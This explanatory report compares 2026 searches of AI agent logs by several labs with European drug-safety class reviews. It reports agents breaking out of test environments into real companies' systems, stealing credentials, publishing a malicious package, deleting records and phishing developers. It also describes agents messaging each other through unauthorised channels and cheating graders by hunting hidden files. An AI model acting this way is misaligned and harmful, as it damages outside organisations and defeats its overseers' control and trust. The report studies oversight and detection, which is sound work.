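# Industry-Wide Reviews of AI Agent Logs After One Lab's Incident: Does Drug Safety Offer a Workable Model?

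## What is a look-back through agent logs, and why compare it with drug safety?

A look-back is a search of existing records for events that nobody noticed when they happened. For AI companies ("labs"), these records are agent logs, which record what AI agents did while a company trained, tested or used them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began such a search on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI, a competitor, disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Drug regulators have a similar, older practice. When a new harm is found in one drug, they often make the manufacturers of similar drugs check their own products. Labs might be able to work the same way, with an incident at one prompting a search at all of them.

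### Agents and the records they leave

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents, which run in a loop and work out for themselves how to get a task done, from chatbots, which answer a user turn by turn. An agent fixing a bug may open files, run the program, read the error message, edit a line and run the program again without a human stepping in.

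The stored record of one such run is a transcript. It starts with what the agent received: the task, any rules and the available tools. It then records a loop in which the model writes out some reasoning, takes an action and gets a result. It ends with the agent's submission and the grade, if there was one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that the loop can run to thousands of steps, and that signs of intent often appear in the reasoning before any action reflects them. The grade alone can leave out important differences between runs. In their example, one coding agent fails because of a small syntax error and another fails by deleting a whole branch of a project's code, but both get the same failing grade.

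A model's written reasoning can be wrong, though. In one run that Anthropic later made public, the model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while the model was working on the real internet. Anyone searching the logs therefore also needs the network and system records from the same run, which show what the machine connected to. "Agent logs" here means both the transcripts and these records.

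Labs have enormous numbers of transcripts, mostly because machines generate them automatically. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts a task repeatedly and a grader scores each attempt, which can leave a transcript. Evaluations, the tests that labs run to find out what a model can do, add more. Dubois and colleagues describe a modest one with 40 security puzzles and ten runs of each, which makes 400 transcripts, each with room for 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Ordinary use by customers and the lab's own staff also produces transcripts. When Anthropic widened its search after the summer's first findings, it drew on roughly 481 million transcripts from training, evaluations and other sources. A simple first pass for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, about one in fifty. That was still too many for any team of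 people to read, and a Claude model reviewed them.

### What counts as a look-back

The trigger is the event at one lab that starts look-backs at others. In July 2026 it was OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's subsequent review of 141,006 past evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Within a day of starting, Anthropic had found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

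Live monitoring differs from a look-back, even when the same software does both, because a monitor watches an agent at work and can intervene. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that the company built after the July findings. When this monitor flags an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A look-back happens too late to intervene, but the trigger has shown the searchers a kind of event that the builders of earlier monitors may never have thought to look for.

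A look-back also differs from routine checking after the fact. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling finds common problems but often misses rare ones. A random 1% sample of those 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six that mattered.

In an investigation, people start from a known event and work out how and why it happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports one. It follows a single chain of events from an agent's first stray note in May to the security alert in July, and looks for causes in how the company had trained and tested the models. In practice, investigations and look-backs overlap. OpenAI's investigators also searched old training runs, which was in effect a look-back, and found rare cases of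 agents communicating through channels they were not supposed to have. When a look-back turns something up, an investigation usually follows.

Incident reporting, finally, means telling someone outside, such as a regulator or a public database, about an event. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that existing AI incident databases hold only what the press has covered or somebody has chosen to submit. Both depend on somebody noticing the incident. The organisations in Anthropic's July findings could not have reported a break-in they had missed, and Anthropic had nothing to report until it searched. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm, and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly have led to harm. A look-back can search for both, and probably should, because an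 agent that reached the internet and did no damage there got through the same security gap as one that did.

### Why medicine keeps watching after approval

WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* describes pharmacovigilance as the science and activities of detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of medicines and vaccines. The word refers mostly to work done after a product goes on sale. Before then, companies test drugs on relatively few, carefully selected people and follow them for a limited time.

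In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) examined the files of 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median medicine had been given to only 1,787 people before approval, or 333 if it was an "orphan" drug (one for a rare disease). For drugs that people take for years for conditions that are not life-threatening, an international guideline from 1994 recommends testing on at least 1,000 people in total, including 300 for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline gives no reasons for these numbers.

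Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 people who take it. The chance that a trial of 1,787 people contains no case at all is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,787, or about 84%. If there is a case, it is probably the only one, and the doctors running the trial may well attribute it to something else. Once a million people are taking the drug, it will cause liver failure in about a hundred of them. The way the drug is used also changes after approval. People with other diseases take it alongside other medicines and for longer, according to EUPATI, a European programme that teaches patients about medicines. Some harms appear only under those conditions.

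Tests of AI models before release have a similar weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that its own tests had not indicated misbehaviour as severe as the look-back found. It also acknowledges that it had never tested its models on a security exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. One difference from drug trials, where the harm falls on volunteers, is that Anthropic's models reached outsiders during the tests. One of those models was an internal research model with no planned general release. An AI look-back that covered only products on sale would have missed all of these cases.

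Drug regulators use "signal" to mean information that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a product and a harm, and that is strong enough to justify checking. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) distinguishes a signal from a conclusion and sets out several stages of checking, after which the agency may find that it cannot establish a causal link. The incident that triggers a review of AI agent logs is usually better established than a signal. In OpenAI's case, nobody doubted that its agents had done what the company said they did, but it was unclear whether other labs' agents had done anything similar.

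According to the European Medicines Agency, a signal often concerns every medicine with the same active substance, but sometimes it concerns only one formulation or a whole class. A class is a group of products that share the suspected cause of the harm. Statins, for example, all lower cholesterol by blocking the same liver enzyme. A class review examines every member of the class after a signal in one of them.

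### The argument

Stated as an argument, the case for carrying this practice over to AI rests on four premises:

1. The members of a class share causes of harm, so a harm in one makes the same harm more likely in the rest.
2. Past records can reveal cases that nobody noticed at the time.
3. Someone can make every member look.
4. The results from different members can be compared.

If all four premises hold, an incident at one lab is a good reason for every comparable lab to search its logs, and the combined results will show how widespread the problem is. Later sections test each premise. Some premises are better supported than others, and each would weaken the argument in a different way if it were false.

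Other labs have reason to search their logs only if they share the causes of the first lab's incident. The events of July 2026 don't fit this neatly. Anthropic's search found cases, but Anthropic stressed that they differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, while Anthropic's had used an internet connection left open because of a misunderstanding with a testing contractor. Either a "shared cause" can be fairly broad, such as persistent agents doing hacking exercises with their usual safeguards off, or Anthropic was lucky in what it chose to look for.

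The claim about past records has the best support so far, because Anthropic's logs did contain incidents that nobody had noticed. But the company's July search, though serious, missed one of them. It overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

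The power to compel reviews looks weakest at present. European drug law places duties on the companies that sell medicines, and the European Medicines Agency's guideline uses "shall" for those duties and "should" for advice. Anthropic wrote in July that it would "encourage other AI labs to perform similar reviews", which is weaker than even a "should". If no one can require a review, only willing labs will search their logs, and outsiders cannot tell whether a lab that reports nothing found nothing or never looked.

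To compare their results, the labs would need a common case definition, meaning a written test for what qualifies as an instance, and a common denominator, meaning the number of runs in which the event could have occurred. Anthropic's July result was three incidents or six runs, depending on what is counted, and a second lab could easily count differently. Without common standards, the lab that searches hardest will look the most dangerous, and every lab will have a reason to search less.

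### Two differences visible from the start

A lab has nearly complete records of what its agents did, while drug regulators mostly have nothing comparable for patients. The European guideline deals mainly with signals from spontaneous reports, which exist only when a doctor or patient notices a problem, suspects the drug and reports it, and many never do. A transcript exists whether or not anyone suspected a problem. *Scheming in the wild*, a 2026 study of AI misbehaviour based on transcripts that users had posted online, treats these as valuable because they are evidence of the interactions themselves, whereas other sources offer only accounts of them. A lab can also count its runs, whereas a regulator often has only a rough idea of how many people took the drug.

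AI look-backs have an advantage over pharmacovigilance here, but the logs are not always complete. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no storage. If an incident triggers a look-back in July, the logs of a customer's run in May may already be gone.

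The other difference weakens the comparison. A medicine's active substance stays the same for as long as it is on sale, so what doctors learn about it this year will still be true in ten years, but AI models change within months. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By the time Anthropic published its assessment of the four incidents, it was testing newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It had put off a close study of the January case partly because the model was old and had been trained rather differently.

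Findings about an old model still have some value, though. In a reconstruction of one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. Some causes also lie outside the model. All four incidents happened in exercises that the same contractor had built, and changing the model does not fix a badly configured exercise.

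## What did labs find when they searched their logs in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic and OpenAI described searching their own past logs. Google, and probably Meta, learned of their cases from Irregular, a testing company that all four labs used.

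### The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its infrastructure. OpenAI's security software raised an alert on July 19, and by July 20 OpenAI had connected the two events. It disclosed its part on July 21.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both limits. They left messages for one another on an internal server that held software packages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved 198. They then searched other companies' systems for answers. By July 12 they had administrator control over several groups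 of Hugging Face's servers, and they took a limited amount of private data. Agents running an internal research model did most of this, though agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

Signs had been appearing for two months. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. On May 26, an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who later had to respond did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. On July 4, the agents' heavy use knocked the package server offline. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board. The evaluations then resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

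Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some of the signs and did not act on others. OpenAI already used software to monitor models' written reasoning during many of its training runs, but not during these evaluations. According to OpenAI, the version it had in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

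The records from May and June therefore contained the pattern well before it harmed anyone outside. A search of the logs in June for agents exchanging messages would probably have found it. But one team had already seen part of the evidence, and this did not lead anyone to stop the runs.

### Anthropic's first search

On Thursday, July 23, Anthropic began reviewing its logs to check whether Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. It found signs of this in some of the 141,006 runs and stopped all its security evaluations the same day. On Friday it identified three incidents. On Monday, July 27, it notified Irregular, which had built the exercises, and contacted the three affected organisations. It published its findings on July 30.

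All three incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and bring back a secret. The instructions incorrectly told Claude that it had no internet access. The earliest incident was in April.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model's reasoning eventually acknowledged that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
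- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

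Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have caught these incidents earlier by reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Once Anthropic had a reason to look, it found them in only a day. This is the summer's best evidence for triggered look-backs, because the logs had been there since April and another company's disclosure prompted the search.

### What the first search missed

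The July search was fast partly because Anthropic used what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent works out where to look. As a result, the search missed the transcripts of a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. This was a failure of coverage, the share of the relevant logs that a look-back searches. The incident was a single run in which the model broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. It brought the total to seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

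The wider search that followed covered 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as July's. It included training environments, the logs of agents working under other agents, many evaluations unrelated to security, and everything from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes the company's models for dangerous abilities. The first stage picked out transcripts containing web addresses or public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

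This result is much more reassuring than July's, but it depends on where Anthropic set the threshold for severity. The company did not publish a count of less severe events, such as runs in which a model reached the internet and did little there. Confidence in the result also depends on how well the two stages detect real cases, a statistical question covered in a later section.

The later assessment also revised Anthropic's account of the incidents it had already found. According to the assessment, Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which the July post had mentioned. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that the research model decided to stop. But when its researchers later restarted that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also dropped its July view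 that the incidents were mainly operational failures and put more weight on faults in the models' reasoning.

The quick disclosure was still reasonable, because the affected companies needed to know and at least two of them had not noticed anything. But anyone who treated the matter as settled on July 30 would have had the wrong number of incidents and too mild an account of the worst one. A system of look-backs would need at least two reports from each lab, an early one for the victims and a later one for everyone who wants to learn from the results.

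On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's evaluations. Anthropic had not designed its searches to cover this case, and treats it separately because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. By the institute's account, the model invented false identities online, slipped harmful code into a genuine software project and aimed phishing emails at real developers. Because the institute ran the test, a complete history of the model required records from at least two organisations.

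### OpenAI's wider review

Anthropic searched a large set of old runs for incidents, while OpenAI started from a known incident, the Hugging Face intrusion, and widened its search. On July 28, a week after disclosing the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) published the first results of a review that covered both the intrusion and the broader activity of its models.

OpenAI found "a small number of cases" in which models had used publicly exposed login details to access other services. Four accounts on four services were part of the Hugging Face incident. The models used one account to relay outgoing traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI also mentioned "a few accounts" that models had accessed during other evaluations. It found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion, which compromised a whole platform rather than just individual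 accounts.

This is harder to interpret than Anthropic's result. OpenAI did not say how many runs it had searched or what period they covered, either in July or in its August 26 summary. It also said "a few" instead of giving an exact number. The comparison with Hugging Face sets a very high bar, because an incident could be much less serious and still matter a great deal to the organisation affected.

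By August the review was focusing more on causes. OpenAI tuned software to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, then used it to review the reasoning, actions and final outputs of agents in training and evaluation. In one training run that contributed to the main model, it found that two behaviours had become more common as training went on: complicated cheating, such as hunting for hidden files or the code that graded the task, and unauthorised communication between agents. OpenAI also described an agent that was asked to recreate a software package but instead got hold of the original, copied it into its submission and received a high score.

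Unlike a list of break-ins, these findings show a habit developing in training before it did any damage outside the lab, and another lab could look for the same trend in its own runs. They don't show how many outsiders OpenAI's models had affected.

By the first week of August, OpenAI had acknowledged that one of its models had also reached the internet during one of Irregular's tests and compromised a website that shared a name with the fictional target. It is unclear whether the "few accounts" in the July 28 update included this incident.

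### How the news reached Meta and Google

Irregular builds simulated computer networks and runs unreleased models through them, often thousands of times within two or three days. Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, that it had worked with one customer on the problem, disabled the exercise and reviewed all the relevant logs. The customer was almost certainly Anthropic, because Irregular dated the first public disclosure of the issue to July 30. A spokesperson later told Axios that Irregular had notified all the "relevant labs" in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

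If that is right, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its logs, Anthropic's findings led Irregular to search its own, and Irregular's search turned up cases at other labs. Only the first step resembles a review in which each lab responds to a rival's incident. The last step depended on the labs having hired the same contractor.

Meta disclosed its case on August 5. A spokesperson confirmed to Fortune that a model had behaved much as other companies' models had, and promised a "full retrospective" once Meta had the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Meta did not name the model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) named it based on a report in The Information, a technology news site. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1 in July.

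One case in one contractor's exercise is little evidence of what is in the rest of a lab's logs. On August 7, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent Meta a letter asking whether any of its models had previously gained unauthorised access to the internet or to outside systems, whether it was confident that it had found the full extent of the access, and which federal agencies it had told (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). To answer the first question properly, Meta would have had to search its past logs. The letter asked for a reply by September 7, but it was only a request. Meta's retrospective seems to have appeared by the middle of September, because on September 16 Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, complained that Meta had given just fifteen words to the website its model had breached.

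In early August, a reporter asked Irregular whether the three labs already named were the only ones affected. The company would not say, replying that its investigation was continuing and that it could not go into details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said it had already told every relevant lab by then, one of which was Google.

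Google confirmed its cases on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. In May, its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during an Irregular exercise whose fictional target again had a real company's name. The model stopped when it identified the companies as real, Sabin reported. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying that the model had mistaken the websites for part of the test. Google had contacted the affected companies. It had not thought the incidents required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

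### Who knew, and when the public found out

| Case | When the lab knew | When the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | One team saw signs in late May; security alert on July 19 | July 16 (the break-in); July 21 (OpenAI's part) | Hugging Face's announcement, then OpenAI's |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic's own report |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | August | After August 31 | Anthropic's later assessment |
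| OpenAI: Irregular's exercise | Late July, according to Irregular | By the first week of August | OpenAI's acknowledgement |
| Meta: Irregular's exercise | Late July, according to Irregular | August 5 | A press report and Meta's confirmation |
| Google: Irregular's exercise | End of July | September 18 | A press report, then Google's confirmation |

Anthropic published its first incidents six days after identifying them. Google took about seven weeks, and its confirmation came after a newspaper story. For most of that time, outsiders trying to work out how widespread the problem was had an incomplete list of labs, while Irregular and Google both knew of a missing entry.

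Irregular's mid-August post made this worse. The company wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but elsewhere in the post it mentioned only "some of the relevant parties". A reader in August could reasonably have concluded that the list was complete, but Google did not comment for another month.

### One issue or many?

Irregular described the cases as one issue arising from a single evaluation scenario. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concluded that a single badly configured test is a problem of managing a supplier. Constantin contrasted this with four labs losing control of four models, which would concern what the models can do.

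Several labs' cases did involve the same coincidence of names, and anyone who treated the disclosures as independent events would have overestimated how much they revealed about the models. But Anthropic had described three incidents in three different scenarios, and only one depended on a shared name. Irregular's post examined that one in detail and passed over the malicious software package and the scan of 9,000 targets. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with a shared root cause are still separate incidents. He is right, at least for the victims, because the organisation whose credentials leaked through the software package would have been no safer if Irregular had picked a better name for a fictional company.

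The overlap also makes the labs' numbers hard to add up. Irregular wrote that different models had attacked the same real domain and that this incident involved "a few" of its customers, so two or three labs may each have correctly counted the same organisation. Anthropic's four incidents, Google's three, Meta's one and OpenAI's one add up to nine, but the models may have harmed fewer separate organisations in Irregular's exercises. Irregular was in the best position to give a total without duplicates, but it did not publish one.

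Irregular did publish a rate of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 "advanced simulations". Anthropic's July figures were six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The two rates have different denominators, so they are hard to compare even though they look consistent. Anthropic's denominator covers security evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet, including some that Irregular did not build. Irregular did not explain which of its simulations qualified as advanced.

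Accounts differed somewhat on whether the internet connection had been a mistake. Anthropic called it a misconfiguration that neither company had known about before the log review. Irregular also called the access unintentional, but said realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. An unnamed source told Axios that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for evaluations that typically had internet access. A lab that believed the access was normal would have had no reason to treat it as a warning sign when searching its logs.

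The Record found in August that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators. It contrasted this with the UK institute, which had named the models in its own case, given the number and nature of the incidents and timestamps for their detection, and promised an independent review. The institute published its report in the same month as Irregular's, so such detail was possible at short notice.

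The searches differed in scope as well as openness. Anthropic's eventually became the widest search within a single company. OpenAI looked more deeply into how its models had learned their behavior, but published less about how much it had searched. Google's public statements in September described the three cases and the repairs to the tests, but did not mention a wider search of its own logs. Only Irregular could compare several labs' models in the same exercise, but it could see only the exercises it ran, so it would have missed a model that got out during ordinary training or in another contractor's test.

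## How does a problem with one drug lead to a review of its whole class?

In the summer of 2026, word of agents breaking into outside systems spread from lab to lab through one company's disclosure, a shared contractor and the press. No one was responsible for asking other labs whether they had the same problem. In medicine, this is a regulator's job. The European Union has a standing procedure for working out whether a suspected side effect is real and which other drugs may share it, and another, called a referral, for reaching one decision that applies in every member state. The EU's largest recent class review started in 2018 with one supplier's blood-pressure drug, and two years later it covered almost every medicine on the European market.

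### From a report to a recommendation

Reports of suspected side effects go into EudraVigilance, an EU database. Companies and regulators have to search it for signals, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends doing so at least every six months. Signals can also come from trials, published research or regulators elsewhere.

Whoever finds a signal has to validate it, which means checking that the evidence justifies a closer look. They consider whether the drug's leaflet already mentions the harm, how serious the harm is and how good the case reports are. A report counts for more if the symptoms began after the patient took the drug, went away when the patient stopped taking it and came back when the patient started again. The EMA also tells them to remove duplicate reports before counting cases.

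A validated signal goes to one regulator, which has 30 days to decide whether it deserves discussion at EU level. This step, called confirmation, does not settle whether the drug caused the harm. If the signal involves several drugs that different regulators oversee, confirmation by one regulator is enough. A regulator that declines to confirm a signal must give a reason, which the EMA passes on to the companies.

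Confirmed signals go to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the EMA's drug-safety committee, whose members come mostly from national regulators. PRAC decides how urgent the signal is and who will lead the assessment. It can also extend the signal to other active substances in the same class, which turns a question about one drug into a class review. PRAC can do this without proof that the other drugs cause the harm, as long as they plausibly might.

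The EMA then sends PRAC's questions to the companies within two working days. A company normally has two months to send back a "cumulative review" of all relevant evidence from its case reports, its trials and the scientific literature, along with its own conclusion. PRAC takes another two months to assess the answers, and the companies can comment on a draft. A signal that needs only one round therefore takes about five months from validation, plus any wait for the next meeting, but some signals need several rounds.

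These requests generally go to the makers of the original product, not to every company that sells a copy. That makes sense because a generic contains the same active substance as the original and its maker usually knows less about it. AI reviews would have less reason to limit requests this way, because labs' models are not copies of one another and each lab holds logs that nobody else has.

Companies should report urgent problems faster, within three working days of identifying them. A major safety action outside the EU, such as another country suspending the drug, can count as an urgent problem. The EMA asks companies to use this channel only for problems that cannot wait, so that less urgent reports don't overload it.

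At the end, PRAC may recommend a new warning, a further study, an inspection or only routine monitoring. In a related procedure, the joint assessment of companies' periodic safety reports, PRAC normally adopts one wording for all the products involved, whichever company makes them, according to EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026). If the evidence does not establish a causal link, regulators call the signal "refuted", but new data can reopen the question.

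The EMA publishes PRAC's agendas, its recommendations, and a running list of every signal the committee has discussed, so outsiders can see which questions PRAC asked, including those that led to no action. No such list exists for the searches AI labs ran in 2026.

### Referrals and the American route

PRAC can also recommend a referral, in which the European Commission or a member state asks the EMA to answer a question for the whole EU. Many medicines have only national approvals, and without referrals each country could reach its own conclusion about the same drug. One type of referral deals with the safety of medicines that have a single EU-wide approval. In this type, PRAC makes a recommendation, and the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), which also assesses new drugs, turns it into a formal opinion. Only the Commission can start this type of referral, and EMA's *Questions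 and answers* on the procedure states that a company cannot.

The CHMP can also run a referral without PRAC, as it did for the blood-pressure drug in 2018. The problem then was contamination, a manufacturing fault rather than an effect of the drug itself. That referral, the most useful precedent for AI look-backs, therefore did not go through the signal procedure. At the end of such a referral, the Commission issues a decision legally binding in every member state.

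In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fills most of these roles itself. It collects reports, investigates, publishes its findings in notices called Drug Safety Communications and asks companies to change their labels. The FDA also does more of the analysis. PRAC would usually ask a company to review the data, while the FDA may combine the trials of several companies or query Sentinel, its network of organisations that hold health records.

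### One supplier's valsartan

Valsartan belongs to a family of blood-pressure drugs called sartans. In June 2018 Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that supplied valsartan to several manufacturers, reported finding an unexpected impurity, N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), in its product. NDMA is one of a group of chemicals called nitrosamines, and regulators regard it as a probable human carcinogen because of its effects in animals. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) linked the impurity to changes in how Huahai made the drug.

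The Commission started a referral on July 5, while national authorities recalled the medicines that contained Huahai's valsartan. The referral was mainly about Huahai, but the CHMP was also to consider, as a precaution, whether other valsartan was affected. By August 10 the EMA had learned that valsartan from a second supplier, Zhejiang Tianyu, also contained NDMA, at much lower levels (*Update on review of valsartan medicines due to detection of NDMA*, 2018).

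The risk to any one patient was small. The EMA estimated that the contamination could cause one extra cancer for every 5,000 people who took the highest dose daily for seven years, according to the Belgian medicines agency's *Update on review of certain recalled lots of valsartan medicines*. That is still twenty times the 1 in 100,000 extra risk that the EMA later accepted for a lifetime of treatment.

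The CHMP then worked out how NDMA could form. EMA's retrospective *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) describes how manufacturers used sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent. A solvent in the same mixture could break down into an amine, a nitrogen compound, and the nitrite could turn this amine into NDMA.

Once the CHMP knew the cause, it requested test data on four other sartans (candesartan, irbesartan, losartan and olmesartan) because manufacturers made them with the same kind of reaction. Some batches contained NDMA, and in September 2018 the referral was formally widened to include all four. Further testing found other nitrosamines, which formed in the same way from different amines.

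The class here consisted of drugs that shared a manufacturing step, so it was narrower than "blood-pressure drugs" or even "sartans". Every company could check whether it used that step. The review ended in April 2019, and companies got two years to examine their processes, test their products and make changes. Tests had found no nitrosamines or only very low levels in the vast majority of sartan medicines, according to EMA's *Nitrosamines*, a later notice that aligned the rules for sartans with those for other drugs. Even so, the recalls had caused critical shortages.

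In September 2019 the EMA began reviewing ranitidine, a heartburn drug, after reports that it too contained NDMA. The sartans had been contaminated during a manufacturing step, but ranitidine itself seemed to break down into NDMA over time, and possibly also inside the body. A search limited to that manufacturing step would have missed the problem. The EU suspended all ranitidine medicines in 2020.

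### The request to every manufacturer

On September 26, 2019, the EMA (2019) asked every company that sold a chemically synthesised medicine in the EU to check it for nitrosamines. This included generics and medicines sold without a prescription. In mid-2020 regulators extended the request to biological medicines, which manufacturers produce with living cells or organisms. The companies had to take three steps:

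1. Evaluate the risk. The company looks for any way in which nitrosamines could form in the medicine or get into it, from reagents and recycled solvents to packaging and storage.
2. Test. If there is a risk, the company tests the medicine and reports any nitrosamine it finds, whatever the amount.
3. Make changes. If the tests find a problem, the company alters the process, the recipe or the packaging and applies to amend its marketing authorisation, the licence to sell the drug.

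Companies could not check everything at once, so the EMA told them to prioritize their products. The EMA's *Questions and answers on “Information on nitrosamines for marketing authorisation holders”* (2020) suggested starting with drugs that people take in high doses or for long periods. It gave companies six months for the risk evaluation and three years for the remaining steps.

| Step | Original deadline | Final deadline, chemical medicines | Final deadline, biological medicines |
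|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation | March 26, 2020 | March 31, 2021 | July 1, 2021 |
| Testing | September 26, 2022 | September 26, 2022 | July 1, 2023 |
| Applications for changes | September 26, 2022 | October 1, 2023 | July 1, 2023 |

Regulators extended the deadline for the risk evaluation twice, from six months to eighteen in total. They first moved it to October 1, 2020, because of the pandemic, according to GMP-Verlag's *News about GMP/cGMP*. By August 2020 they had moved it to March 31, 2021, as RAPS (2020), a professional body for regulatory staff, reported. The second extension was meant to give companies time to act on new recommendations that the CHMP had issued in June.

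Regulators formally kept the testing deadline for chemical medicines, although companies had warned in December 2021 that there might not be enough laboratory capacity. By mid-February 2022, seven months before the deadline, the EMA had test results for 39% of the at-risk chemical products with a single EU-wide approval. In July 2022, regulators gave companies another year to apply for changes to chemical medicines. Heads of Medicines Agencies' *Information on nitrosamines for marketing authorisation holders* attributes the extension to new science, especially on nitrosamines that form from the active substance itself. The EMA also cites the difficulty of developing tests sensitive enough for all the products at risk.

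### What the companies found

Companies completed the risk evaluation for 98% of centrally authorised chemical medicines and 92% of biological ones, according to EMA's *Highlights from the second meeting of the Nitrosamine Implementation Oversight Group (NIOG)* (2021). They identified a risk in 16% of the chemical medicines but only 1% of the biological ones. Extending the review to biological medicines therefore turned up few risks, although nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

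By April 2023 the share of chemical medicines at risk had risen slightly to 17%. About 15% of those, or roughly 20 or more products, contained nitrosamines above the acceptable limit, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *European regulator finds at least 20 medicines with significant nitrosamine contamination*. That is about one in forty of the centrally authorised chemical medicines. One of the contaminated products was varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. Because patients had alternatives, the EMA had asked its manufacturer to recall it and stop releasing new batches until it met the limit.

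These figures exclude the many medicines approved only nationally. The EMA also reports high compliance with the risk evaluation for those medicines, but gives no percentage.

The scope of the review also widened while companies were carrying it out. At first, regulators worried mostly about small nitrosamines like NDMA, which form during manufacture. After 2020 they received more and more reports of nitrosamines that form when the active substance reacts with traces of nitrite in a tablet's other ingredients. This type now makes up the vast majority of those reported. The EMA cites an estimate that around 40% of marketed medicines could be vulnerable because of the structure of their active substance. A company could have answered "no risk" in good faith in 2021 and been wrong by 2023, and the EMA expects companies to revisit their evaluations whenever new information appears.

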